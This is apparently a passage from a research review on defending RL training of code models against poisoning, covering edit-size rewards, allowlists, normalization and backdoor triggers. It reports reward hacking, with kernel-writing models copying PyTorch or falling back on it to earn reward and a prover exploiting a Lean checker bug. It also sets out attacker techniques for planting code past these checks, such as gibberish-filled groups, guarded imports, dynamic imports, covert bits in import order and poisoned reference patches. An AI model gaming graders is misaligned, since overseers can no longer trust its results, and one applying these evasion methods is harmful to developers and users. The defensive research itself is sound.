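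The best run used a β of only 0.05, but when every completion is correct, GRPO's rescaling magnifies even a small penalty, just as it magnifies a small bonus for layout.

**A post-hoc refiner** is a second model that shortens a finished patch. Luo and colleagues trained one, called RECAP, on 5,540 examples, most of which paired a long patch with a shorter one. They tested it on four repair systems, whose patches changed, on average, 242% more lines than the developers' patches. RECAP reduced the excess to 4%.

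In its most cautious mode, RECAP returns the shorter patch only if it passes the tests, and otherwise keeps the original. The resulting patches were 19% larger than the developers', and each system resolved between 23 and 42 more issues. Part of this gain probably comes from making a second attempt and using the tests to choose between the two.

RECAP, like normalizing delivered text, protects the user but leaves the model's habits unchanged. Training the model on the shortened patches could remove those habits, but that training would be off-policy.

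**Verified edit precision** checks which edited lines the repair needs. Zhan and colleagues' method, PreciseCoder, starts from a reference repair and replaces one of its changes with the model's corresponding change. If the program still passes the tests, the model has fixed that fault. PreciseCoder then looks for the smallest part of the model's change that repairs the fault and counts any other edited lines as unnecessary.

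Precision is roughly the share of edited lines that are necessary, and recall is the share of faults that the model fixed. PreciseCoder combines them into one score, F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reward is two-thirds test result and one-third F1. Suppose a model edits four lines to fix a one-line fault and passes the tests. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.4. Before rescaling, its reward is 0.8, while a one-line repair gets 1.

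**Similarity to a reference patch** replaces the tests altogether. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, compared each patch with the one that human developers had merged into the project. A patch in the wrong format scores −1, and any other scores between 0 and 1 according to a standard Python function for comparing sequences:

similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both patches

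If the reference has 200 characters and the model reproduces it but adds 100 more, the similarity is 400/500, or 0.8. If the model writes only half of the reference, the similarity is 200/300, or 0.67. The reward discourages both additions and omissions, but it also gives a low score to a correct repair that looks different from the developers' version. Trained with this reward, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified.

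Zhan and colleagues compared three of these remedies on 1,205 programs with single-line bugs. The table gives the pass rate and average number of edited lines for models of three sizes.

| Method | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.5%, 15.3 lines | 41.2%, 13.7 lines | 72.9%, 7.4 lines |
| GRPO with tests only | 55.1%, 13.8 lines | 63.9%, 11.9 lines | 76.3%, 7.9 lines |
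| Size penalty (EA-GRPO) | 53.3%, 3.7 lines | 59.3%, 3.5 lines | 77.3%, 2.7 lines |
| Refiner (RECAP) | 38.1%, 2.9 lines | 47.6%, 2.7 lines | Not tested |
| Verified precision (PreciseCoder) | 55.3%, 3.0 lines | 62.5%, 3.0 lines | 79.3%, 2.6 lines |

Zhan and colleagues developed PreciseCoder themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful. On SWE-bench Verified, their 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7% of issues, compared with 28.1% after test-only training and 27.1% with the size penalty. Its successful patches were on average 29% longer than those written by the projects' developers, compared with 58% longer after test-only training and 37% longer with the size penalty.

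### When smallness costs correctness

In the table, the size penalty lowers the pass rate by 1.8 points for the smallest model and 4.6 points for the middle one, compared with test-only training, but does not lower it for the largest. Ke and colleagues mostly found no loss, and their 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on Python with the penalty (91.2%) than without it (89.8%).

The strength and timing of the penalty matter. When Ke and colleagues set β to 0.2 and applied the penalty as soon as half of a group was correct, the pass rate on Python fell to 85.1%, below the untrained model's 86.3%. Similarly, when Zhan and colleagues rewarded only F1 and gave the test result no separate weight, their 4-billion-parameter model passed 50.0% of tasks instead of 55.3%.

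Shortening a patch without testing it can break many more fixes. Luo and colleagues took patches from a system that had resolved 333 issues and ran them through a tool that separates bug fixes from unrelated changes. The shortened patches resolved 217 fewer issues, because the tool often removed code that the fix needed. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to shorten the patches instead, the number of resolved issues fell by between 29 and 44 per system.

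### Tasks without a smallest edit

Most of these methods need a reference repair. Zhu and colleagues use one to calculate the excess, Zhan and colleagues to locate the faults, and Wei and colleagues to judge similarity. EA-GRPO's reward needs only the broken program and its tests, though Ke and colleagues created their broken programs from working ones. Developers who collect real bugs may have no reference, or one that includes unrelated changes.

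Small edits are also the wrong goal for many tasks. Adding a feature calls for new code, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) calls for a broad rewrite. Zhu and colleagues exclude both kinds of task from their study. A developer could apply the penalty only to repairs, but an attacker could then plant code through the other tasks.

Real bugs are harder to repair than inserted ones. Zhu and colleagues tested their trained models on single-method bugs from real Java projects. Training shortened the 4-billion-parameter model's edits from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, but the model repaired 7.0% of the bugs, compared with 7.4% before training. The training therefore also shortened edits in another programming language, but these results provide little evidence about models that can repair most real bugs.

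### Planted code under a size penalty

In the decentralised experiments of Blagoev and colleagues, planted text spread because it accompanied correct answers and was not penalised. A size penalty lowers the reward for completions that contain it. Suppose a 50-token function needs a one-token repair, and an attacker's completion also contains a planted line of ten tokens. The excess edit size is 11/60 − 1/50, or about 0.16, so under the reward of Zhu and colleagues the completion scores about −0.06, compared with 0.1 for a clean repair.

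Training can still reinforce the planted line if no other completion in the group repairs the program. In a group with three clean repairs, the attacker's completion scores 0.12 below the average, so training makes the line less likely. In a group with three failures, each scoring −0.2, the same completion scores 0.10 above the average, so training makes the line more likely. The penalty therefore protects a model best on tasks it can already solve.

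EA-GRPO may be easier to bypass on hard tasks, because it applies no penalty until 80% of the group is correct. An attacker who writes a whole group can fill half of it with gibberish, as Blagoev and colleagues suggested for a different reason. The group then stays below the threshold, so EA-GRPO doesn't penalize code planted in the correct half.

Planted code also has a smaller excess in a longer program. In a 300-token function, the same ten-token line has an excess of only 0.03. Ke and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their measure, which treats one changed line out of three the same as ten out of thirty.

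Methods that count edited lines, such as PreciseCoder, miss additions to a line that the repair had to change anyway. An attacker could add a second condition to such a line without increasing the count, though counting tokens would detect it. An attacker might also make the repair depend on a planted line, for example by defining a needed variable there. PreciseCoder would then treat the line as necessary, provided the repair stayed within a small allowance for exceeding the reference's length.

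These measures do not cover all the text a model writes. Zhu and colleagues' metric ignores comments, and it compares only function bodies, so it would also miss an import placed above them. None of the measures covers the reasoning a model writes before its code.

One model's reasoning can influence the code another model writes. GPT-5.6 Sol's edit precision rose by 4.6 points when Zhan and colleagues gave it reasoning from their trained 9-billion-parameter model. Reasoning from an untrained model lowered the pass rate of a 27-billion-parameter model by 7.4 points. These experiments involved no planted behaviour, but they suggest that harmful habits could also pass between models through reasoning, which edit metrics don't cover.

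### How much can one token change?

In half of the tasks in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, undoing the inserted bug takes a single-token edit, so one token was enough to make the program fail. Typical changes replace < with <=, swap True and False, or remove the word "not". In security code, a change this small can turn off the check that a website's certificate is genuine.

The researchers kept only bugs that the tests detected, but an attacker needs one that the tests miss. If a function has 100 tokens and each could be replaced with ten others, the attacker can choose from 1,000 one-token changes and 495,000 two-token changes. Most would visibly break the program, but a size limit does not exclude the rest.

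Similarity rewards also give high scores to tiny harmful changes. If a model copies a 200-character reference patch but omits one character, the similarity is 398/399, or 0.997, even if the omission makes the patch dangerous. If the other completions in the group are less similar to the reference, training would make the dangerous version more likely.

### Two lines in the Linux kernel

In 2003, someone tried to plant a small harmful change in the kernel of Linux, the core of the operating system. The main copy of the code was in a system called BitKeeper, and a second system, CVS, held a duplicate. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) describes how an intruder apparently broke into the CVS server and added two lines to a function called wait4:

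```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
        retval = -EINVAL;
```

The lines look like a check that returns an error when a program uses an invalid combination of options. But the second condition uses =, which assigns a value in C, instead of ==, which compares two values. It therefore sets the user ID to 0 rather than testing whether it is 0. That ID belongs to root, the account with full control of the machine, so any program that called wait4 with those two options would have gained this control.

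The pair of options worked like a trigger. According to InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013), the lines would normally have no effect, because a program had to pass the invalid values deliberately. Ordinary tests would probably have missed the backdoor for the same reason.

The intruder also disguised the change. Szepe (2003) pointed out in *Re: BK2CVS problem* that an extra pair of parentheses stopped the compiler from warning about the single equals sign. Linux Today's *KernelTrap Linux Kernel Back Door Attempt* reports that the CVS records falsely named kernel developer David Miller as the author.

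Larry McVoy, the founder of the company behind BitKeeper, discovered the change because it had no link to a record of approval. In a message to the kernel developers' mailing list, *Re: BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) admitted that he had missed the single equals sign until another reader pointed out the line. The backdoor never reached a released version of Linux, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*.

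The two lines contain 25 tokens. Suppose an attacker added them, along with a one-token repair, to a function of 102 tokens, the median length in the benchmark of Zhu and colleagues. The excess would be 26/127 − 1/102, or about 0.195, which equals the average excess of the frontier models before they were told to preserve the original code. A reviewer used to those models' repairs would see nothing unusual in the size of the edit.

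A size penalty would discourage adding these two lines. It would do much less if the function already checked whether the user was root, because an attacker could then delete one equals sign, which replaces only a single token.

Minimal edits are easier to review, but Zhan and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that such edits may also make subtle errors harder to spot, and they recommend human review. The Linux case suggests that developers should also record where each reference patch came from and who approved it, since that record exposed a change that McVoy had misread.

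### Patches that pass the tests but leave the program vulnerable

Vulnerable patches can pass tests even when nobody intends harm. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven coding agents on 150 security tasks and obtained 1,030 usable attempts. They manually reviewed the patches that passed the available functional checks but failed a security scan, and confirmed that 170 were vulnerable, or 16.5% of the usable attempts.

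In one task, an agent had to fix code that built a system command from user input, which could let users run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed.

In 82 of the 170 patches (48.2%), the agent left out a necessary protection. Another 52 (30.6%) introduced a new vulnerability, and the remaining 36 (21.2%) contained a protection that was too weak. All seven agents used GPT-4o mini, which is much weaker than the models now available, so the failure rate may not apply to current agents.

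Newer models pass far more security tests, but the tests may be too narrow. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks in an existing benchmark of vulnerability repairs. That benchmark checks each patch against one known attack input, so a patch can pass by suppressing the crash without fixing its cause.

Rewards for small edits could make missing protections more common. Suppose a reference repair replaces one token in a 50-token function and adds a ten-token security check that the tests do not cover. The reference has an edit distance of 11/60, or 0.18. A model that omits the check has a distance of 0.02, an excess of −0.16 relative to the reference. It scores 0.26 under Zhu and colleagues' reward, while a model that reproduces the reference scores 0.1.

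EA-GRPO would also favour the shorter patch. PreciseCoder would count the security check as unnecessary if the program passes its tests without it, so adding the check on a separate line would lower the precision score. Only the similarity reward would penalize leaving it out. To avoid rewarding this omission, a developer needs tests that fail when a required protection is missing.

### When the reference is poisoned

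A reward for small edits depends on the reference patch, the repair the developer treats as correct. If an attacker poisons that patch, training can reward the harmful change.

This risk is most direct when a model is rewarded for similarity to the original change. Wei and colleagues collected merged changes from 4.6 million public repositories and removed those that were extremely large or written by bots. An attacker could create a project, merge a small harmful change into it and describe the change as a bug fix. If that change entered the training set, a model would get the highest reward for copying it exactly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same change would also teach the model to copy it.

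The excess edit distance is less exposed to tampering with the reference patch because it uses only the patch's size. If an attacker adds harmful lines to the patch, the reward for every passing repair rises by the same amount, so the smallest repair still scores highest. However, the larger patch also lets a model add more code before its score drops below that of a failed repair.

Poison in the original program is harder to remove. Zhu, Ke, Zhan and their colleagues all created training tasks by inserting bugs into working solutions. If a solution already contained a harmful line, that line would appear in both the broken program and the reference. A model that deleted it would make a larger edit and receive less reward, so training would favour leaving it in place. If the model had to write out the whole function, its rewarded output would also include the harmful line. This might teach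 the model only to copy existing code, or it might make the model more likely to write the line elsewhere, but none of the studies tested this.

An attacker who controls both the program and its tests can ensure that only a harmful change passes. For example, the attacker could submit a secure function as the "broken" program, with a test that fails unless the model turns off a certificate check. The smallest edit that passes would be changing True to False. PreciseCoder would count this change as fully precise, and EA-GRPO would reward it more than any longer repair.

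## How far do lists of permitted packages and operations protect?

An allowlist restricts what a model's code may use, so it would reject the attacker's library in the decentralised experiments of Blagoev and colleagues. A limit on edit size restricts only how much code the model may add, and could let the library through because importing it takes one line. Most measurements in this area concern packages that models invent by mistake. None comes from training a model under an allowlist, so we can only infer how they apply to poisoned training.

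### Three places to enforce a list

A developer can parse each completion and reject it if it imports anything unlisted. From a line such as `import numpy as np`, the checker takes numpy and ignores the alias np. The check also works on completions from outside contributors, but it is easy to get wrong. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a coding agent that retries whenever it finds a suspicious package name. An early version mistook aliases such as np and ordinary words such as "github" for packages, and ran out of retries on 55 of 70 prompts.

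Raj and Sahu then confined the search to code and added a table of packages whose install and import names differ, such as opencv-python, which is imported as cv2. On an overlapping set of 60 prompts, the agent now ran out of retries on 18. In training, a working program would lose its reward for each false alarm.

A second option is to run every program on a machine where only the listed packages exist and the network is closed. Importing anything else raises an error, and the program normally fails its tests. The spelling of the import doesn't matter here, because the package is simply not there. However, a program can ignore the error:

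```
try:
    import helperlib
except ImportError:
    pass
```

If helperlib is an attacker's package, these lines do nothing on the grading machine, so the program can still pass every test. Training would then reinforce the import along with the rest of the completion. If the model later wrote the same lines on a machine that had the package, the attacker's code would run. A developer who relies on a restricted machine should therefore also parse the imports.

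The third option is to use constrained decoding to mask unlisted names during generation. The model then can't write those names where the mask applies, and no completion is wasted on them.

### PackMonitor step by step

In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a mask for installation commands. Their list was the index of PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, which then held 706,618 names.

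Before the model runs, PackMonitor compiles the list into an automaton, a network of states in which each step reads one character. Every path from the start to a marked end state spells a listed name. PackMonitor also arranges the model's vocabulary by spelling, because the model writes tokens of several characters while the automaton reads characters one at a time.

During generation, a parser tracks whether the model is writing ordinary text, ordinary code or an installation command inside a code block. PackMonitor does not restrict ordinary text or code. Once the model has written `pip install`, PackMonitor sets the probability of every token to zero unless it would keep the package name on a path through the automaton. It allows a space or a line break only when the name is complete. A space starts another package name, and a line break ends both the command and the restriction.

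Suppose the list contains only numpy, numba and pandas. After "num", the model can continue with "py" or "ba", but not with "eric", because no listed name begins with "numeric". It must add "y" after "nump" and end the name after "numpy".

The table shows results on HFuzzer, a benchmark in which a second model keeps writing new programming tasks. The percentages are shares of all recommended packages.

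| Model | Invented packages before | Invented packages with PackMonitor | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 0% | 1.98 s, then 2.24 s |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 0% | 2.43 s, then 3.01 s |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 0% | 0.80 s, then 0.86 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 0% | 0.90 s, then 1.15 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 0% | 1.53 s, then 1.65 s |

With PackMonitor, answers took 7% to 28% longer. Liu and colleagues put the added time at 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but they measured 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama. Most of the potential delay comes from building the automaton, which takes about 4.4 seconds for a list of this size. It can be built once and stored, and loading the stored copy takes 0.08 seconds. When they rebuilt it for every request, answers took 2.8 to 6.2 times as long as without PackMonitor.

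On a second benchmark, two of the models started with much higher rates, 16.14% for DeepSeek-Coder and 26.28% for CodeLlama. Fine-tuning on data without invented packages lowered these to 2.66% and 10.27%, and PackMonitor lowered both to zero. Fine-tuning also reduced DeepSeek-Coder's score on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor did not change the score, as expected, since such exercises seldom call for an installation command.

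The rate of invented names is zero by design, because a name counts as invented only if it is missing from the registry that supplied the list. The recommended package may still not suit the task. In one example from the paper, a model suggests "google-protobuf", which does not exist, for Google's Protocol Buffers library, whose package is named protobuf. A model that has written "google-" under the mask cannot go back, so it must finish with a listed name that begins the same way. Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this produces a real but useless package.

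The mask also covers less than the phrase "zero package hallucinations" suggests. It applies to `pip install` commands in chat answers, but not to import statements, requirements files or the configuration files that build a software environment. For a training task where the grader runs a program the model wrote, a developer would have to extend the mask to imports.

### How often do models invent packages?

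An invented package name is a security risk because anyone can register it. In an attack that researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker finds names that models often make up, publishes malware under them and waits for someone to install a package that a model suggested.

The rates of invented packages depend heavily on the model and on what counts as one case. In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) measured the share of prompts that led to at least one invented package, which ranged from 0.22% to 46.15% across eleven models and three programming languages.

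*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) analyses 199,840 answers collected in April 2026 from five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one nonexistent package. These rates are about the same as those of the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a malicious package under one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that an attacker could collect names on this scale for about $1,160.

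Several defences try to make models invent fewer package names without forbidding any. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them, none an allowlist mask, on eight small models and four programming languages. The paper also repeated the test with hostile prompts that told the model to install and use a nonexistent package. The table shows the three defences that did best on ordinary prompts, with the average share of invented packages across all 32 combinations of model and language.

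| Defence | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 73.2% |
| Always choosing the most probable token | 25.6% | 74.7% |
| Having the model review and revise its answer | 25.6% | 59.9% |
| Adding real package names from the registry to the prompt | 18.1% | 59.3% |

Adding names from the registry helped most. It lowered the rate by 10.7 points in Python and 24.9 in Rust, but raised it by 12.7 points in JavaScript. One of the more elaborate methods, which compares predictions from the model's early and late layers, raised the overall average to 38.0%.

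Djire and colleagues also scored whether the recommended packages suited the task, and found that reducing invented names did not always make the recommendations more useful. Always choosing the most probable token gave the best balance on ordinary prompts, but it offered no protection against hostile ones.

The hostile prompts most closely resemble poisoning, because an attacker who contributes training prompts can also name a package in them. Methods that only adjust probabilities did little to stop models from repeating the name. A mask would block it regardless of the prompt, unless the name is on the list of permitted packages.

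### Which names belong on the list?

An allowlist of every package in a registry excludes unregistered names, but an attacker can easily register an invented name and have it added at the next update. According to Churilov, neither PyPI nor npm, the main JavaScript registry, reviews a newcomer's first upload.

About half of the 179 package recommendations that Raj and Sahu's agent flagged as suspicious were for packages that already exist on PyPI. Many had names resembling those of well-known projects, such as skimage for scikit-image. The agent flagged them because of their names and registry records, which doesn't show that any of them is malicious. One of them, taskgraph, belongs to Mozilla.

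About 82% of the information their classifier used came from the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a page on GitHub. An attacker could probably fake both. Records of past malware are firmer evidence. Churilov found that at least 23 of the package names the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

A registry can also be an unreliable grader in training. Churilov describes a method that trains models to stop inventing packages by using the registry to label each name as valid or invented. The method's developers warn that if an attacker registers an invented name before it is labelled, training will treat the malicious name as correct. A verifiable reward that checks only whether a package exists would have the same weakness.

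It is unclear how often attackers have this opportunity. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study were registered within six months, and one of those packages contained malware. But six months is a short time, and 1% of a long list may give attackers enough names to use.

A curated list, in which a person approves each entry, avoids these problems because registering a package doesn't add it to the list. Freezing the registry at an early date is an alternative that takes less work. Krishna and colleagues treat a package as invented if its first release came after the model's training data ended. An allowlist built on the same rule would exclude every name that someone registered later in response to the model's mistakes, but it would keep older malicious packages.

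### Permitted axioms and banned library calls

The same idea applies to operations. In the proof language Lean, an axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms (propext, Quot.sound and Classical.choice), but a file can declare more. The line `axiom shortcut : False` assumes a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The keyword `sorry`, which marks an unfinished proof, has the same effect through the axiom sorryAx.

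Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, so a grader can accept a proof only if it uses no axioms beyond the three permitted ones. This check is stricter than searching the text for "sorry" because it also finds gaps inherited from an earlier lemma or created by another command.

Models do find gaps in proof checkers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, and in 2025 Lean users traced several of its surprising successes to a bug in Lean 4.9.0 that hid an unfinished step. Checking which axioms these proofs relied on would probably have exposed them, because an unfinished step still depends on the axiom sorryAx. A list of permitted axioms doesn't restrict a proof's comments or the names of its lemmas, so an attacker could still plant text there.

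Tasks on GPU kernels need a different restriction. A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The model typically receives a calculation written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write its own kernel that gives the same result faster. In its 2025 account of Kevin-32B, a model trained to write kernels, the company Cognition described three ways in which smaller models in its experiments had earned reward without doing this:

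- It copied the PyTorch version, which gives the right result by definition.
- It wrote a faulty kernel and added code that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed.
- It built its answer as an extension of the reference program, so that the original PyTorch code still ran.

The developers responded by giving zero reward to answers that used PyTorch's ready-made functions or contained no kernel. This ban covers only what its writers thought of, and the same calculation may be available under another name or in another library. An allowlist would instead name the few operations an answer may use, such as reserving memory and starting the kernel.

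In both cases the developers wanted to stop a model from being rewarded for work it had not done. The same rules would have denied the reward to a correct-looking completion in which an attacker had planted one of these shortcuts, but they would not have removed an irrelevant phrase from a comment.

### When a listed package turns malicious

An allowlist records a past decision, and a package can change after it is approved. In September 2025, the JavaScript developer Josh Junon entered his login details on a website that imitated npm. The attackers used his account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week, including chalk and debug. Their code replaced the recipient's address in cryptocurrency payments made through a browser. It would have done little on a grading machine, which makes no such payments, but the attackers could have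 published any other code the same way.

These packages would have been on almost any sensible list for JavaScript, so a list of names alone would have let the new versions through. A developer can reduce this risk by listing exact versions, each with a cryptographic hash. The hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes it. Before installing a package, the computer recalculates the hash and stops if it differs from the listed one.

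Pinning the version number would have been enough to avoid the September releases, because npm does not let anyone replace the files of an existing version. Checking the hash also protects against the registry, or a company's local copy of it, delivering a different file under the same version number. Both measures must also cover the dependencies of listed packages, since many projects used debug only through another package.

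A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone listed it, but not that the file was safe then. If a developer had made the list during the attack, the hash would have pinned the malicious version. Pinned packages also don't get later security fixes until someone updates the list. A developer can wait a week or two before accepting a new release, since other users often discover an attack quickly.

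PackMonitor's published rules allow only package names after `pip install`, so they don't permit version numbers. A developer who wanted to combine the mask with pinning would have to extend the rules.

### Ways around a list, and harm within it

A program can build the name of a package while it runs. In Python, the call `importlib.import_module("helper" + "lib")` loads helperlib, but a parser that reads only import statements finds only importlib, which is part of the standard library. A developer can ban importlib and the functions that run text as code, but Python has many indirect ways to reach those functions. Running the program on a machine without the package is the better defence, as long as the program cannot download it.

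If an allowlist blocks the attacker's library, the attacker can paste the library's functions into the completion instead of importing them. The program then uses only permitted packages and may pass its tests. A size penalty would discourage this, but only in repair tasks.

Code that uses only permitted packages can also do harm. Python's standard library includes functions that delete files, start other programs and send data over the network. The requests package checks a website's identity by default, but the setting `verify=False` turns this check off, and a list of permitted packages can't prevent that. Forbidding the setting would take a list of permitted operations, and someone would have to decide for each function which arguments are safe, which may depend on the task. None of the package studies measured how much harm remains possible under either kind of list.

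An attacker can also influence which package the model chooses. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) altered a file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads with every task, to steer the agent towards a made-up package called awesome_request. On ordinary Python tasks, five open-weight models used that package in 21% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and the type of task. The effect was strongest on the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The rate fell to zero when the file contained the package's name only in heavily disguised form or not at all.

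These results come from giving instructions to finished models, not from training them. A curated list would have stopped the attack, because awesome_request would not have been on it. A list of the whole registry would have allowed the package as soon as the attacker registered it. The experiments did not include steering a model from one listed package to another, which may be easier because the model has already learned both names and neither looks unusual.

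A list of permitted packages also leaves the choice among those packages unchecked. If a list contains four interchangeable packages for sending web requests, the choice can carry two bits of a hidden message. An attacker can also use it to train the model to prefer a package that the attacker hopes to take over later. A developer can remove this choice by listing only one package for each purpose, though this makes the list narrower.

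### What a narrow list costs

The strictest practical list for Python allows only the standard library. In *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) gave six models from 2024 the same 112 Stack Overflow questions. The answers imported 87 different libraries, of which 36 (41.4%) were in the standard library and 47 (54.0%) were not, so a standard-library list would exclude more than half. The other four (4.6%) matched neither group, mostly because a package's import name differed from its installation name.

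These figures count each library once, however often the models used it, so they don't measure how many questions would become unanswerable. Some questions could probably be answered well without the excluded library. The outside libraries were mostly old and popular, with a median age of almost eight years. A list of a few hundred well-known packages might therefore cover most such tasks, though Latendresse and colleagues did not test this.

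An incomplete list of permitted packages rejects valid code. Package registries omit standard library modules such as os and math, which come with the language. Djire and colleagues found that leaving these modules off the list raised the apparent share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 32.3%. A grader with the same omission would withhold reward from correct programs that use these modules and teach the model to avoid them.

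Lists also go out of date. Churilov first checked names against lists from 2025, then repeated the check with the live registries and handled import names better. Every model's rate of apparently invented names fell by about a fifth. Churilov made both corrections at once, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from outdated lists. Among the names that all five models seemed to invent, import names were a larger problem than outdated lists, since 26 of the original 127 were correct imports of real packages.

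The usual remedy is to refresh the list regularly, as PackMonitor's developers recommend, because an old list blocks some useful new packages. But if the list covers the whole registry, each refresh also admits whatever attackers have registered since the last one. Reviewing additions by hand avoids both problems but takes time.

When a model can't use a library, it has to write the missing function itself. The replacement is usually longer than a call to the library and has been used and tested by far fewer people. This matters most for encryption, passwords and file formats, where a small mistake can create a vulnerability that ordinary tests miss. None of these studies measured how much longer the code became or how many more faults it contained.

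Reimplementation can also conflict with a reward for small edits. Suppose the reference repair for a 50-token function adds a ten-token call to a library that the allowlist excludes, and the model writes 100 tokens of its own code instead. The reference has an edit distance of 10/60, or 0.17, and the model's version has 100/150, or 0.67. The excess is 0.5, so under the reward of Zhu and colleagues the working repair scores −0.4, below the −0.2 for a program that fails. A developer who combines an allowlist with such a reward should check that every reference repair uses only listed packages, or remove the tasks where it doesn't.

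## What does normalizing an output before grading achieve?

Normalizing a program before grading removes differences that shouldn't affect its reward. Unlike an allowlist, which withholds reward from a program that uses something unlisted, a normalizer rewrites every program and passes it on to the grader. Unit tests mostly ignore such differences already, since renaming variables doesn't change what a program does. Normalization therefore matters most when the grade depends on the program's text, as it can with a judge model, a comparison with a reference solution, or a tampered test that checks the source file for the attacker's preferred layout.

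Normalizing an output before grading limits only what the grader can reward, because the trainer still applies that reward to the raw tokens. The best measurements of normalization as a defence against poisoning concern programs that a model reads rather than writes. The studies of judge models involve no attacker, so their relevance to poisoning is inferred.

### Five steps on one function

Suppose a model has written this function, which adds up the prices in a file and applies a tax:

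```
import math
import csv

def order_total(path, tax_rate):
    # The contract says to round up.
    total_cents = 0

    for row in csv.reader(open(path)):
        total_cents = total_cents + int(row[1])
    return math.ceil( total_cents*(1+tax_rate) )
```

Stripping comments removes the largest hiding place, because a comment can contain any text. It also removes explanations that a later maintainer would need, such as why the code rounds up. A few comments affect how the program runs, such as one on the first line that tells Python which character encoding the file uses. Docstrings, the descriptions at the top of a function, are strings and not comments, so they survive this step and can contain just as much planted text.

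A formatter such as Black then applies standard spacing, quotation marks and line breaks, which removes the stray spaces in the last line. It also removes any style the user asked for, such as single quotes, so a grader that receives only the formatted version can't reward the model for following that request. Black keeps some of the programmer's choices, such as a single blank line between statements like the one after `total_cents = 0`, so ten statements in a row have nine places to hide a bit.

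Sorting the imports puts csv before math. Five imports can appear in 120 different orders, so their order can encode almost seven bits. The order usually makes no difference to the program, but Python runs a module's code when it first imports it, so sorting can break a program in which one module has to load before another.

Renaming local variables in order of appearance turns `total_cents` into `v1` and `row` into `v2`. The attacker can no longer choose the names, but a reader can no longer tell that the total is in cents. The names `path` and `tax_rate` should stay, because other code may call the function with `tax_rate=0.2`. The function now looks like this:

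```
import csv
import math

def order_total(path, tax_rate):
    v1 = 0

    for v2 in csv.reader(open(path)):
        v1 = v1 + int(v2[1])
    return math.ceil(v1 * (1 + tax_rate))
```

The last step is to compare syntax trees instead of text. A syntax tree is the structure Python builds when it reads a program, in this case two imports and a function that contains an assignment, a loop and a return statement. It doesn't record blank lines, unnecessary brackets, or whether the author wrote 1000 or 1_000. By this point normalization has removed what makes code pleasant to read, so the grader can't judge readability.

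Programs that do the same thing can still have different syntax trees. Writing `v1 += int(v2[1])` in the loop instead of `v1 = v1 + int(v2[1])` changes the tree but not the result. A rule that merged the two forms would be right for numbers but wrong for lists. With lists, `+=` changes the existing list while the longer form creates a new one, so the programs behave differently if another variable refers to the original list.

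### Normalizers already in use under a reward

*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) describes a reward built on such a normalizer. The method trains a model on programming problems that have no reference answers, so it samples several programs and uses their agreement instead. It parses each program, replaces the names of variables, functions and arguments with placeholders, hashes the resulting tree, and groups programs with the same hash.

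The method was not designed as a defence, but it could help against an attacker who submits many copies of one program. Suppose eight honest programs have the same structure but different variable names, and an attacker adds four identical copies of another program. The attacker would win a vote on the raw text by four to one, but a vote on the trees would favour the honest structure by eight to four.

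*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) rewards similarity between the features of a program's syntax tree and those of a reference solution, so layout can't affect the score. The study also considers a reward from Pylint, a program that checks code quality. By default, Pylint checks for missing docstrings and badly chosen names, so a developer who normalized the code first would remove some of what Pylint is meant to check.

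### Triggers made from ordinary code

The most direct evidence on normalization and poisoning comes from attacks that teach code models to respond to a trigger. Older attacks of this kind inserted something unusual into a program, such as a strange variable name or a statement that never runs. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, instead replaced common code with a rare equivalent. For example, a loop in C normally starts like this:

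```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
```

Ye and colleagues deliberately chose code patterns that formatters such as Black do not change. One pattern moves all three parts of a `for` loop out of the brackets, which only 1.71% of the C programs in a large public collection did. They put such patterns into training examples and changed the labels or target outputs to match. For instance, a model trained to find faulty code learned to call faulty code sound when the pattern appeared. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on all four main tasks.

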